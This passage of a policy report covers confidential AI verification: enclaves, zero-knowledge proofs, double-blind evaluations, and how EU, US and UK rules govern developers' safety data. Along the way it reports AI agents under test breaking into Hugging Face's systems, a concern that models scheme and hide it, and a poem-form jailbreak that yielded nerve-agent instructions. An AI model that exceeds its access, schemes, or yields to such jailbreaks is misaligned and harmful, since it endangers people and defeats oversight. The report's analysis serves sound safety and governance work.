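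The inspector also needs to know that the host has not loaded 800 to compensate for a false item. *ZKPs* (2020), a review of zero-knowledge methods, describes a version in which the host supplies two preloaded films in sealed boxes. The inspector chooses at random which box goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item. If the host has prepared one box for a false item, there is a 50% chance that it will go behind the real warhead, where it would show 1,100. The host's chance of escaping detection ten times in a row is about one in a thousand.

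*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reported a laboratory demonstration. The detectors used droplets in a gel that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. They contained no electronics, so there was no software to rig. But the test objects were small arrangements of metal cubes, which are much easier to compare than warheads in a military building.

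The method also requires a real reference warhead. If the reference is fake, every identical fake will pass, so the inspector might insist on choosing the reference from a deployed missile. The method keeps the secret only when the items match. The inspector can infer from a reading of 900 that 100 counts are missing at that position, so if the host accidentally sets a real warhead down slightly crooked, the readings reveal something about its shape.

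*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies the same principle to records of where warheads are. A country would hand over a cryptographic commitment to each record, which works like a sealed envelope, and later prove facts about the contents without opening it. The prototype combines different countries' cryptographic standards, so neither side has to rely only on the other's. It has run only in simulation. It can show that a country's records are consistent, but not that a particular crate contains a warhead.

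### Secret questions for a secret model

In an AI evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, both sides have secrets to protect. If the developer hands over the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, it risks losing its main product, because anyone who copies them has the model. The evaluator wants to keep its questions secret because a developer that has them could train the model to pass, even by accident. But the developer can read any questions sent to its servers.

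*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that avoided both. The test used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts with a key that even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, a process called attestation, which lets a distant user check the software before sending it secrets.

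Either side can start the enclave, and the side that does gains no special power except to switch it off. Both sides check the attestation, then upload their secrets and the code that will handle them. They may black out parts of the code if those parts use only basic operations from an approved list. These operations, such as adding two sets of numbers, cannot send data out. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should get it.

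The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the cheapest in its family. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with questions no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google saw neither the questions nor the answers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says that AVERI graded the answers from its own test and gave Google a confidential report; nobody published a score.

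In principle, attestation proves that the enclave ran exactly the code that both sides had approved. The pilot fell short of this because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code for running the model. Rebuilding that code from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI accepted the gap. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire against the user. In this test, Google was both the cloud company and the developer from which AVERI was hiding its questions. Nothing suggests that Google read them, but AVERI had to trust Google more than an enclave user is supposed to.

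The pilot needed little computing power. It used a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and Trask and colleagues put the extra computing below 5%, although this figure comes from Nvidia's earlier measurements. Legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. The largest models would need many chips linked by encrypted connections, which the pilot did not attempt. Still, the pilot was a large step up from a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the British AI institute used only public material: the 2019 model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

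Customers also learn little from a successful test unless they know they are using the model that was tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not verify this. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that runs the benchmark inside secure hardware enclaves and lets users confirm that the model answering them is one that complied.

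### Proof without a trusted chip

A mathematical proof can give an inspector some answers without secure hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a developer to prove a test score without showing the weights. The auditor first chooses the scoring method and the range of passing scores. The developer then sends a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test passages only after that, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer runs the test and supplies a proof that the committed weights produced the stated score.

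The auditor learns the score but nothing more about the weights. However, the auditor must know the model's general design. The developer also sees the test passages, so the auditor cannot reliably reuse them. To reduce the computation needed, the developer runs the proof on a rounded copy of the weights, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

Speed is the main limit. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. These timings cover only the main operations, not a complete proof. The largest models have over a trillion weights, roughly 80 times as many as the biggest model in the study.

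The score also has to be computed by a formula, such as one based on the probability the model assigns to each next word in a passage. An auditor could use such a score to check whether the model is more likely to refuse a dangerous request than to comply. This kind of score is poorly suited to a test in which the model spends hours trying to break into a computer network and an expert judges the attempt.

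Faster methods give up some secrecy or certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that its method takes milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof took 388 seconds to produce. But the faster method relies on an assumption about how internal values differ between models, which is a weaker basis than the usual assumptions of cryptography. Each proof also contains some of the model's weights. That may not matter for one proof, but a developer would not want to hand over thousands of proofs.

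Some checks may never be quick. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites earlier research that found limits on how quickly anyone can verify computations that consult an outside source, even when nothing has to stay secret.

### Watching a data centre

States that wanted to limit AI training would need to know what each other's data centres were doing. In 2023 Baker named private and secure methods of inspecting chips as one of two preparations that AI treaties would need. Rival states would find it hard to rely on enclaves because American companies design the chips that the Google pilot used. A Chinese official would have to believe that neither Intel nor Nvidia had given the US government a backdoor.

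*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes equipment that both sides could trust instead. Taps on the network cables would capture all data entering or leaving a group of AI chips, for the two sides to verify later. This would provide evidence of how the host had used its chips, but somebody would still have to decide whether that use complied with the treaty. The design is schematic, and nobody has yet shown that it works in a large data centre.

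Measuring electricity is less intrusive. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much computing a host could hide from an inspector who reads the power meter and checks the number format the chips use. With only that information, the limit on hidden computing is loose. It becomes about 20 times tighter under the strictest set of checks and assumptions, which includes reading the numbers the chips processed. But those numbers may include the developer's weights and data, which brings back the transparency–security trade-off.

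*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, proposes a system that engineers could fit quickly to existing data centres. It also recommends that developers give an independent body cryptographic commitments to every version of a model they save during training, without revealing the versions. The body could then detect whether a developer later swapped one version for another, but it could not tell from the commitments alone whether a model was dangerous.

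Ordinary inspectors could start sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The same review quotes a framework for AI auditing whose highest level combines surprise visits, hardware checks and constant monitoring for deception. That level is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

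### When answers add up

A series of narrow answers can reveal a lot, even if each one reveals almost nothing by itself. Suppose a data centre has used between 0 and 1,000 units of computing power, and a monitor may ask whether it used more than any number the monitor chooses. The monitor asks about 500, then about 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. Ten answers narrow the figure to within about one unit, even if a flawless zero-knowledge proof protects each answer.

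A treaty can prevent this by fixing the threshold and limiting the number of questions. Timing is harder to hide. If a laboratory has to prove every week that it stayed below the threshold, the weeks without a proof show when it is training a large model. Daley warns that a sequence of such attestations may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that records of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine this information with data on power consumption, job advertisements and scientific papers, now or years later.

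Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. This suggests that designers can test for leakage and measure it, for example by having an opponent guess a secret before and after seeing the answers and comparing the results. But success in six tasks does not show that a whole inspection system would withstand a hostile government. Such a government can combine the answers with what it already knows, including from its own spies, and cryptographic proofs do not limit that knowledge.

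### When the answer is the secret

These methods protect the data behind an answer but not the answer itself, which can also be sensitive. For example, an evaluator might ask whether a model can find serious, unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations. If the answer is yes, every government that receives it learns which company's weights are worth stealing. The test may also produce a list of real flaws, which an attacker could use immediately.

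Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to be especially important for cybersecurity tests and for tests by government bodies. In the pilot, Google could not see the model's answers. If an intelligence agency tested a model on the same terms, only the agency would know about any software flaws the model found. The developer could not warn the companies whose software was at risk, and it would have no record to use if it later challenged the agency. Nobody has reported such a case. The danger arises because the design enforces confidentiality but does not limit how the tester uses what it learns.

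### Questions nobody wrote in advance

All of these methods need someone to specify the question beforehand, so they are poorly suited to investigations. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside reviewers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices for an investigation published by the evaluation group METR. MINT Research reports that the reviewers used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board the agents had used to communicate. An enclave could have counted the messages if someone had known to ask, but the reviewers had to read widely to find out what had happened.

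The scope they agreed with OpenAI, however, left out how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, wants outsiders to examine this. It argues that a model may start to scheme partway through training and then learn to hide it, so a test of the finished model would find nothing. Its proposal would give assessors unfinished versions of the model, then the training data, and finally records of how the developer responded to warning signs. Assessors would read the model's written reasoning in bulk, but on machines that the developer controls, with limits on how much data could leave. This form of managed access protects secrets less well than an enclave would.

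*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also lists interviews, document audits and possible code reviews as ways to inspect developers. All of these would also yield collateral information. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) notes that most outside assessors who test a model see only its inputs and outputs, which can hide how it reaches its answers, but that deeper access creates greater security risks.

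An AI model might one day do some of this reading for an inspector. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) runs publicly available language models inside secure hardware, where they answer questions about private documents. An inspector could then ask looser questions than a fixed formula allows, such as whether anything in a set of safety reports contradicts what the company told the regulator. The experiments were small, and one used 250 summaries of Wikipedia articles. A company under investigation would also have a reason to plant misleading text in its documents, and an inspector who saw only the model's answer would have little chance of noticing.

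## What may governments do with AI evaluations and developers' safety data?

Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs are still rare in AI, so a government that checks a model today usually receives the underlying material, which may include test transcripts, risk assessments or the model itself with its safeguards removed. The laws of the European Union, the United States and Britain mostly limit who may see a developer's safety data, meaning its evaluation results, incident reports, safeguard designs and risk assessments. Few published rules limit what a government may do with the data once its officials have them, and the American rules that might do so are confidential.

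### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives officials the strongest powers to compel access. These powers cover general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of work), such as the models behind chatbots. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

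The Commission normally starts with documents. Under Article 91 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 91*), it may request the documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose. If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92 (SpringLex, *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, 2024), after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also test the most capable models to investigate "systemic risks", meaning dangers that could spread across the EU.

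The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such a test works. The Commission specifies what access it wants and by when. That access can include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, as far as needed to keep the test confidential.

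Switching off the logs keeps the test questions secret, but it may also leave the developer with no record of what officials asked its model. Without that record, the developer could not show that the officials had gone beyond their stated purpose. The host of a chemical inspection, by contrast, gets copies of what the inspectors take away.

The Commission made its first requests for information within a month of gaining its investigatory powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because the 29th was a Saturday. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 obliges a developer to answer.

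According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety and security, including how companies protect their models from intruders and insiders, which outside parties test the models, and how companies monitor them after release. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the requests had gone to leading developers, but did not name them. The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, which copyright holders can use to see whether a company has trained on their work. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that the Commission also did not disclose where the recipients were based.

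The security answers are more dangerous to hold, because a full account of how a company guards its model weights would also help anyone trying to steal them.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers that ignore a request, give false answers or refuse access to their models, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The Act sets no comparable fines for officials who misuse the information they receive from developers.

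### European secrecy and its gap

Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who applies the Act to keep what they learn confidential. The accompanying recital, reproduced in DATUREX GmbH's *Recital 167* (2024), lists what this should protect, including trade secrets, national security and the integrity of legal proceedings. Article 78 also allows authorities to request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and they must delete the data when they no longer need them for the original purpose.

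The confidentiality rule does not stop European authorities from exchanging information with each other or issuing warnings. The Commission and the member states may also give confidential information to regulators outside the EU if an agreement with the other country guarantees adequate secrecy. A critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the rule only appears to balance companies' secrets against the needs of regulators. It proposes firmer rights of access on confidential terms. Regulators would then have more information, so limits on its use would matter more.

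Article 78 has no purpose clause like those in EU competition law and the Digital Markets Act. The procedural regulation of July 2026 does have a use limit, but it binds the accused developer and its advisers rather than the Commission. When the Commission accuses a developer of breaking the Act, the developer can see the evidence, and its outside lawyers and technical experts may read the full file, including papers from other companies. None of them may use those papers outside that case or related proceedings under the Act.

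The regulation also requires that the European Commission be told promptly if one of these outsiders goes to work for the developer, or for another company in the same market, within three years after the investigation ends. The experts whom the Commission appoints to test a model have no such reporting duty after they finish. The Commission checks their business ties for at least the previous 12 months and can dismiss them for poor security. Professional secrecy still binds them after their work ends, but an expert who has studied one company's weights could join a competitor the following month.

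A developer could ask a court to fill the gap by treating professional secrecy as a limit on use, as the Spanish Banks judgment did. The EU treaties impose professional secrecy on Commission officials, and the regulation extends it to the appointed experts. The argument is reasonable but untested, and the competition rules in that case also had an express purpose clause. Even if the developer won, officials could open a different inquiry because of what they had read.

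Members of the public can request documents from EU institutions. The institutions can refuse if releasing a document would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

### Testing for Washington

The US government has no general power to demand access to AI models. It relies on agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships.

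According to the announcement, CAISI tests models before and after release and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on models that remained unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, because evaluators can't measure how good a model is at cyberattacks if it refuses to discuss them. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback.

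The stated purposes include voluntary improvements to products, but also giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition". They are broad enough to cover an official using an unreleased American model to judge how far China had fallen behind. The announcement does not address whether a participating agency may reuse what it learns in its own work, or whether a regulator could use it to punish the developer. The agreements themselves may include such terms, but the public cannot tell from NIST's description.

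President Trump added a second channel for access to models with advanced cyber capabilities on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order prohibits using its section on this access to create a compulsory licence.

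NTD's *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026) quotes the clause that makes access subject to requirements on "protection, use, and nondisclosure". The word "use" is the most promising sign of a use limit in the American system. But the quoted phrase comes straight after "intellectual-property", so "use" may only bar officials from copying the model or building products from it, which would still let them act on what the model revealed.

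Only the framework for carrying out the order could settle the question. The White House finished it by early August, but the government has kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

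In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework, though they accepted that parts of it might have to stay secret. One of their objections was that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a commercial disadvantage. A company that knows what the government tests for can prepare its next model, even if it never sees a rival's results.

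Older federal laws apply whatever the framework contains. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority. Offenders face a fine or up to a year in prison, and they lose their jobs. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets, confidential commercial information and properly classified material from public requests. Both laws limit disclosure, so an agency that keeps a test result to itself and acts on it breaks neither. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue competitors that steal their secrets, but it exempts otherwise lawful government activity.

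A written promise could change this, as the guarantee in the old pesticide law did in *Monsanto*. If the framework contains a similar guarantee, a developer might claim compensation when an agency breaks it. But the *Monsanto* guarantee was in a statute, and a court might give less weight to a voluntary framework that the president can withdraw.

### State laws and private auditors

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months or on another reasonable schedule, they send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of their models.

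The law exempts these reports from California's public-records act. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries on internal use. The office or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 does not restrict what those recipients do with the reports. California could therefore give a federal agency an incident report that the developer had never agreed to share with it.

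The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that fails to report, makes false statements or ignores its own published plan. The developer's reports can help prove such a case.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law. From 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

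Two Californian bills of 2025 would instead put more safety data in private hands. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. AB 1405 proposed that auditors of AI systems enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. The criminal law on federal employees would not normally apply to such an auditor, so a developer would rely mainly on its contract and ordinary trade-secret law for protection.

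The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, also relies on private auditors. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, doesn't set up a common auditor appointed by the government.

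The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and hold the first committee meetings by 31 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. Under these arrangements, the detailed findings stay inside the company, but officials can still get information in other ways. At the same meeting, the government reaffirmed its assessment that some AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate, widespread threat to security, so it must have known something about them.

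### Voluntary access in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers voluntarily give it access to their models, often before release. It is not a regulator and has no power to block a model or fine a company.

The government set up the institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI, do research, and share information with policymakers, companies, academics, the public and other countries. The sharing was to be voluntary and subject to existing privacy and data law. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and announced closer work with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, the national security community and the Home Office. Developers should therefore expect that the institute may share findings that have military or criminal uses outside the institute. The general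 descriptions do not specify who receives which findings, leaving the details to the agreements with each developer.

Under English law, unlike the American statutes, a person who receives information in confidence can be liable for using it without authority, as well as for disclosing it. Judges developed this rule in disputes between businesses, but companies can also bring such claims against government departments. In principle the rule covers derivative use. But the developer would have to discover and prove the use, and the department could reply that the access agreement allowed it or that the public interest justified it.

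The institute is subject to freedom of information law, but its department can refuse requests for material that it received in confidence, whose release would harm commercial interests, or that it must withhold for national security. The Official Secrets Act 1989 adds criminal penalties for certain damaging disclosures about matters such as defence and intelligence.

### The regimes compared

The table shows the position as of December 2026. The last column covers officials and others who receive the data. It leaves out the fines on developers, which punish a different kind of misconduct.

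| Regime | What the government receives | Stated purpose | Who else may get it | Use in enforcement or defence | Public-records requests | Penalty for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, answers and access to models, including weights | Checking compliance; investigating systemic risks | Appointed experts, European authorities, some foreign regulators | Enforcement: yes. Defence: no express rule in Article 78 | Institutions may refuse, subject in commercial cases to an overriding public interest | Staff discipline, dismissal of experts, damages claims against the EU |
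| US federal testing | Early access to models, often with fewer safeguards | Understanding capabilities, national security risks and international competition | Evaluators from across government; trusted partners may get the model | Enforcement: no public rule. Defence: national security is a stated purpose | Exemptions for trade secrets and classified material | Prison, a fine and loss of job for unlawful disclosure of trade secrets; no public penalty for misuse without disclosure |
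| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Protecting the public from catastrophic risks | For incident reports: legislature, governor, state agencies, federal government | Enforcement: yes. Defence: no limit on federal recipients | Exempt | No specific penalty in the act |
| White House accord | No routine test results | Checking companies' own controls | Outside auditor and board committee | None provided for | Rarely relevant, because companies hold the reports | None in the accord |
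| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary access to models | Understanding risks and informing policy | Other parts of government and outside partners, as agreements allow | Enforcement: no powers of its own. Defence: works with defence and security bodies | Exemptions for confidence, commercial harm and national security | Civil claims for misuse or disclosure; criminal penalties for some disclosures |

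Almost every penalty in the last column applies only if someone disclosed the information. The clearest exception is the English claim for breach of confidence. The public records column varies least, because all the governments have given developers ways to keep competitors from obtaining the data by requesting it.

### When a test finds that a model can breach networks

Suppose an unreleased model breaks into a copy of a hospital's network during a test, with no human help. It gets in through a flaw, unknown to the manufacturer, in a popular make of router.

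This finding shows that the model can breach a defended network, and it identifies the router flaw that made the breach possible. A government needs the first fact to judge how dangerous a release would be. It doesn't need to know which router was at fault, so the flaw is mostly collateral information, though it is the part an attacker would want.

If the developer makes the discovery in its own laboratory, it can normally warn the router's manufacturer and fix its safeguards before anyone in government learns of the discovery. What happens next depends on where the developer reports it.

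In the United States, a developer that joins the voluntary framework would be giving information about its model directly to the security agencies. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, design the classified tests. The NSA's director decides whether a model is dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA, the White House's cyber and science advisers and representatives of the Department of War. All of these agencies and advisers may lawfully learn at least part of the result.

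They can act on the first part of the finding by agreeing with the developer on which trusted partners should get the model early. For example, early access could let companies that run hospitals repair their networks. The order gives them no power to forbid the release.

The router flaw is a harder case because the NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. Under a policy that the government published in 2017, a panel of agencies decides whether to tell a manufacturer about a newly discovered flaw or keep it for intelligence, military or police use. An agreement with a private company can restrict this choice under the policy. If the flaw emerged from a government test, the decision might therefore depend on what "use" means in the confidential framework. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* forecasts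 that agencies' assessments will pay more attention to how AI affects offensive as well as defensive cyber capabilities, but no public evidence shows that an agency has used a flaw from a developer's safety test in an attack.

A classified test, like a double-blind one, could leave the developer unable to warn the manufacturer, because officials might not be allowed to share the details with the developer's employees who lack security clearances.

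California would learn less, because a break-in during a planned test does not usually meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly covers actual harm or a loss of control. The developer might have to include the danger in its next summary of risks from internal use, and it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it released the model. It could redact the router's name to protect cybersecurity. The attorney general could sue if the developer released the model after promising in its safety plan not to release one with such abilities.

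In the EU, the Commission could ask for the test report under Article 91 and then test the model itself. Its appointed experts would learn the result, and the Commission could warn national authorities. If the evidence indicated a breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage, the procedural regulation would let the Commission temporarily keep the model off the market, even before opening formal proceedings. Such enforcement is an intended use of the finding under the Act.

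A national authority that received the warning might want to tell its country's military cyber unit about the router. Article 78 would require the authority to protect the developer's confidential information, but also to protect national security. The Act leaves national security to the member states and does not expressly forbid the transfer. The developer could cite the Spanish Banks judgment against the transfer, but might never learn that it had happened.

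In Britain, the institute would tell the developer about the flaw and could inform ministers. If its agreement allowed, it could also share the flaw with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps companies defend themselves. The centre is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Under its published process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, GCHQ starts by presuming that disclosure is in the national interest, but it can keep some flaws secret. The institute could not delay the model's release without the developer's agreement.

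A rival AI company would have no right to the test report in any of these places. The router's manufacturer would also have no right to it under the AI Act, the American order or SB 53, even though it is best able to fix the flaw.

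## How could AI safety data be used against a developer or for a rival?

No public evidence shows that anyone has used a developer's confidential safety data to plan an attack, force a concession or help a competitor. But some of the people who hold such data have reasons besides safety to want it. The American agency that would learn of the router flaw also breaks into foreign networks, and the official building the government's system for reporting AI incidents works for a department that blacklisted one of the developers.

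### Flaws that an attacker could use

In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the deputy director of the NSA, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. The NSA was discussing voluntary tests with developers under President Trump's June order. It also wants to use the models itself, and a separate directive that month told defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most capable models quickly. Kosiba did not confirm that any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model. He also did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

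If the NSA used a model on the developer's own servers, the developer could see roughly what the agency was asking, but if the model ran on government computers, the developer would see nothing and would have to rely on the agency's word. Kosiba said that people would "double-, triple-check" that the agency was complying with the law, but the public rules on developers' data mostly cover disclosure.

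The June order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury runs it with the NSA and CISA to coordinate finding, checking and repairing them, as IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models* describes. This should help defenders, because a flaw that a model finds in one company's router may also affect thousands of hospitals. But the NSA could also learn from the clearinghouse which flaws nobody has repaired yet.

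The NSA has kept software flaws for its own use. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals by exploiting a weakness in Windows, and Microsoft's president said the attackers' method had been stolen from the NSA. The case shows that an intelligence agency may prefer keeping a flaw to having it fixed, and that it can lose control of the flaw. That flaw did not come from an AI safety test, and the use of a developer's test findings in an attack remains only a possibility.

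### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest case of a government putting pressure on an AI developer is the 2026 contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted that it must be free to use any technology it acquired for any lawful purpose.

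Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Days later, in February, he declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. The label required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic and threatened a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

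Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the department's internal memo had raised Anthropic's risk level because of its dealings with the press. Lin also found that the department had misunderstood the technology, since Anthropic had no secret way into models running on national security systems. She thought the government's fear of sabotage was hard to reconcile with its continuing talks about using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

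The D.C. Circuit reached a different result on 25 September in a case about a separate designation under another law. It held, two to one, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Anthropic as a risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the legal test depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report that Formosa Deportiva republished.

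No source links this dispute to evaluation data. Lin found coercion, but no one alleged that safety data was misused, and the accounts of the rulings mention no test result, incident report or other material that Anthropic had handed over for a safety check.

The closest connection is that the majority opinion relied, in one sentence, on Anthropic's own admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". Anthropic had been open about those restrictions, so the court was not using confidential material. Still, another developer could reasonably conclude from the ruling that describing its safeguards honestly may help the government blacklist it, and so describe them less fully.

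### Pressure through tests and reports

The government put pressure on Anthropic without any inspection data, but such data could make similar pressure more precise. Suppose a test showed that a company's next model had a dangerous fault that would take months to fix. An official who saw the result would know when the company was likely to be short of revenue and most in need of a government contract.

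The Pentagon has access to much of this information. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, helps run the classified tests. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is building the system through which developers will report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes Michael's role in the task force that Trump set up in autumn 2026. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reported in June that the NSA was still working with Anthropic while Hegseth was removing the company from military work.

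Officials could also use a test to influence when a model is released. The June order does not let anyone block a model, but a company that had promised to wait for the result would lose time if the government was slow. Analysts quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* thought fear of such delays might affect companies' plans. There is no evidence that an official has delayed a test to win a concession.

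### One evaluator, several rivals

Few organisations have the skill to test the most advanced models, so competing developers often use the same testers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have used METR to analyse safety incidents. Both have also used Irregular, a security firm that tests how well models can hack. Irregular was involved in some of the rogue-agent incidents that developers disclosed in 2026, but those incidents are not evidence that it passed one client's data to another.

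A shared evaluator could help a rival without leaking any documents. If it discovers that one company's model will explain how to make a nerve agent when the user asks in the form of a poem, it will naturally try a poem on the next company's model. The second company can then fix a fault it might have missed, partly thanks to its competitor's data. Most people would want this to happen, even though it is derivative use that benefits a rival.

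The same evaluator could also tell the second company how the first had fixed the fault, or that its next model was much better at writing software. The public has less to gain from either disclosure. An evaluator's contract therefore has to separate knowledge of how models fail, which the evaluator may reuse, from knowledge of a particular client's methods and plans. Splitting the staff into separate teams would protect clients better, but the evaluator would be slower to recognise a fault that several models share.

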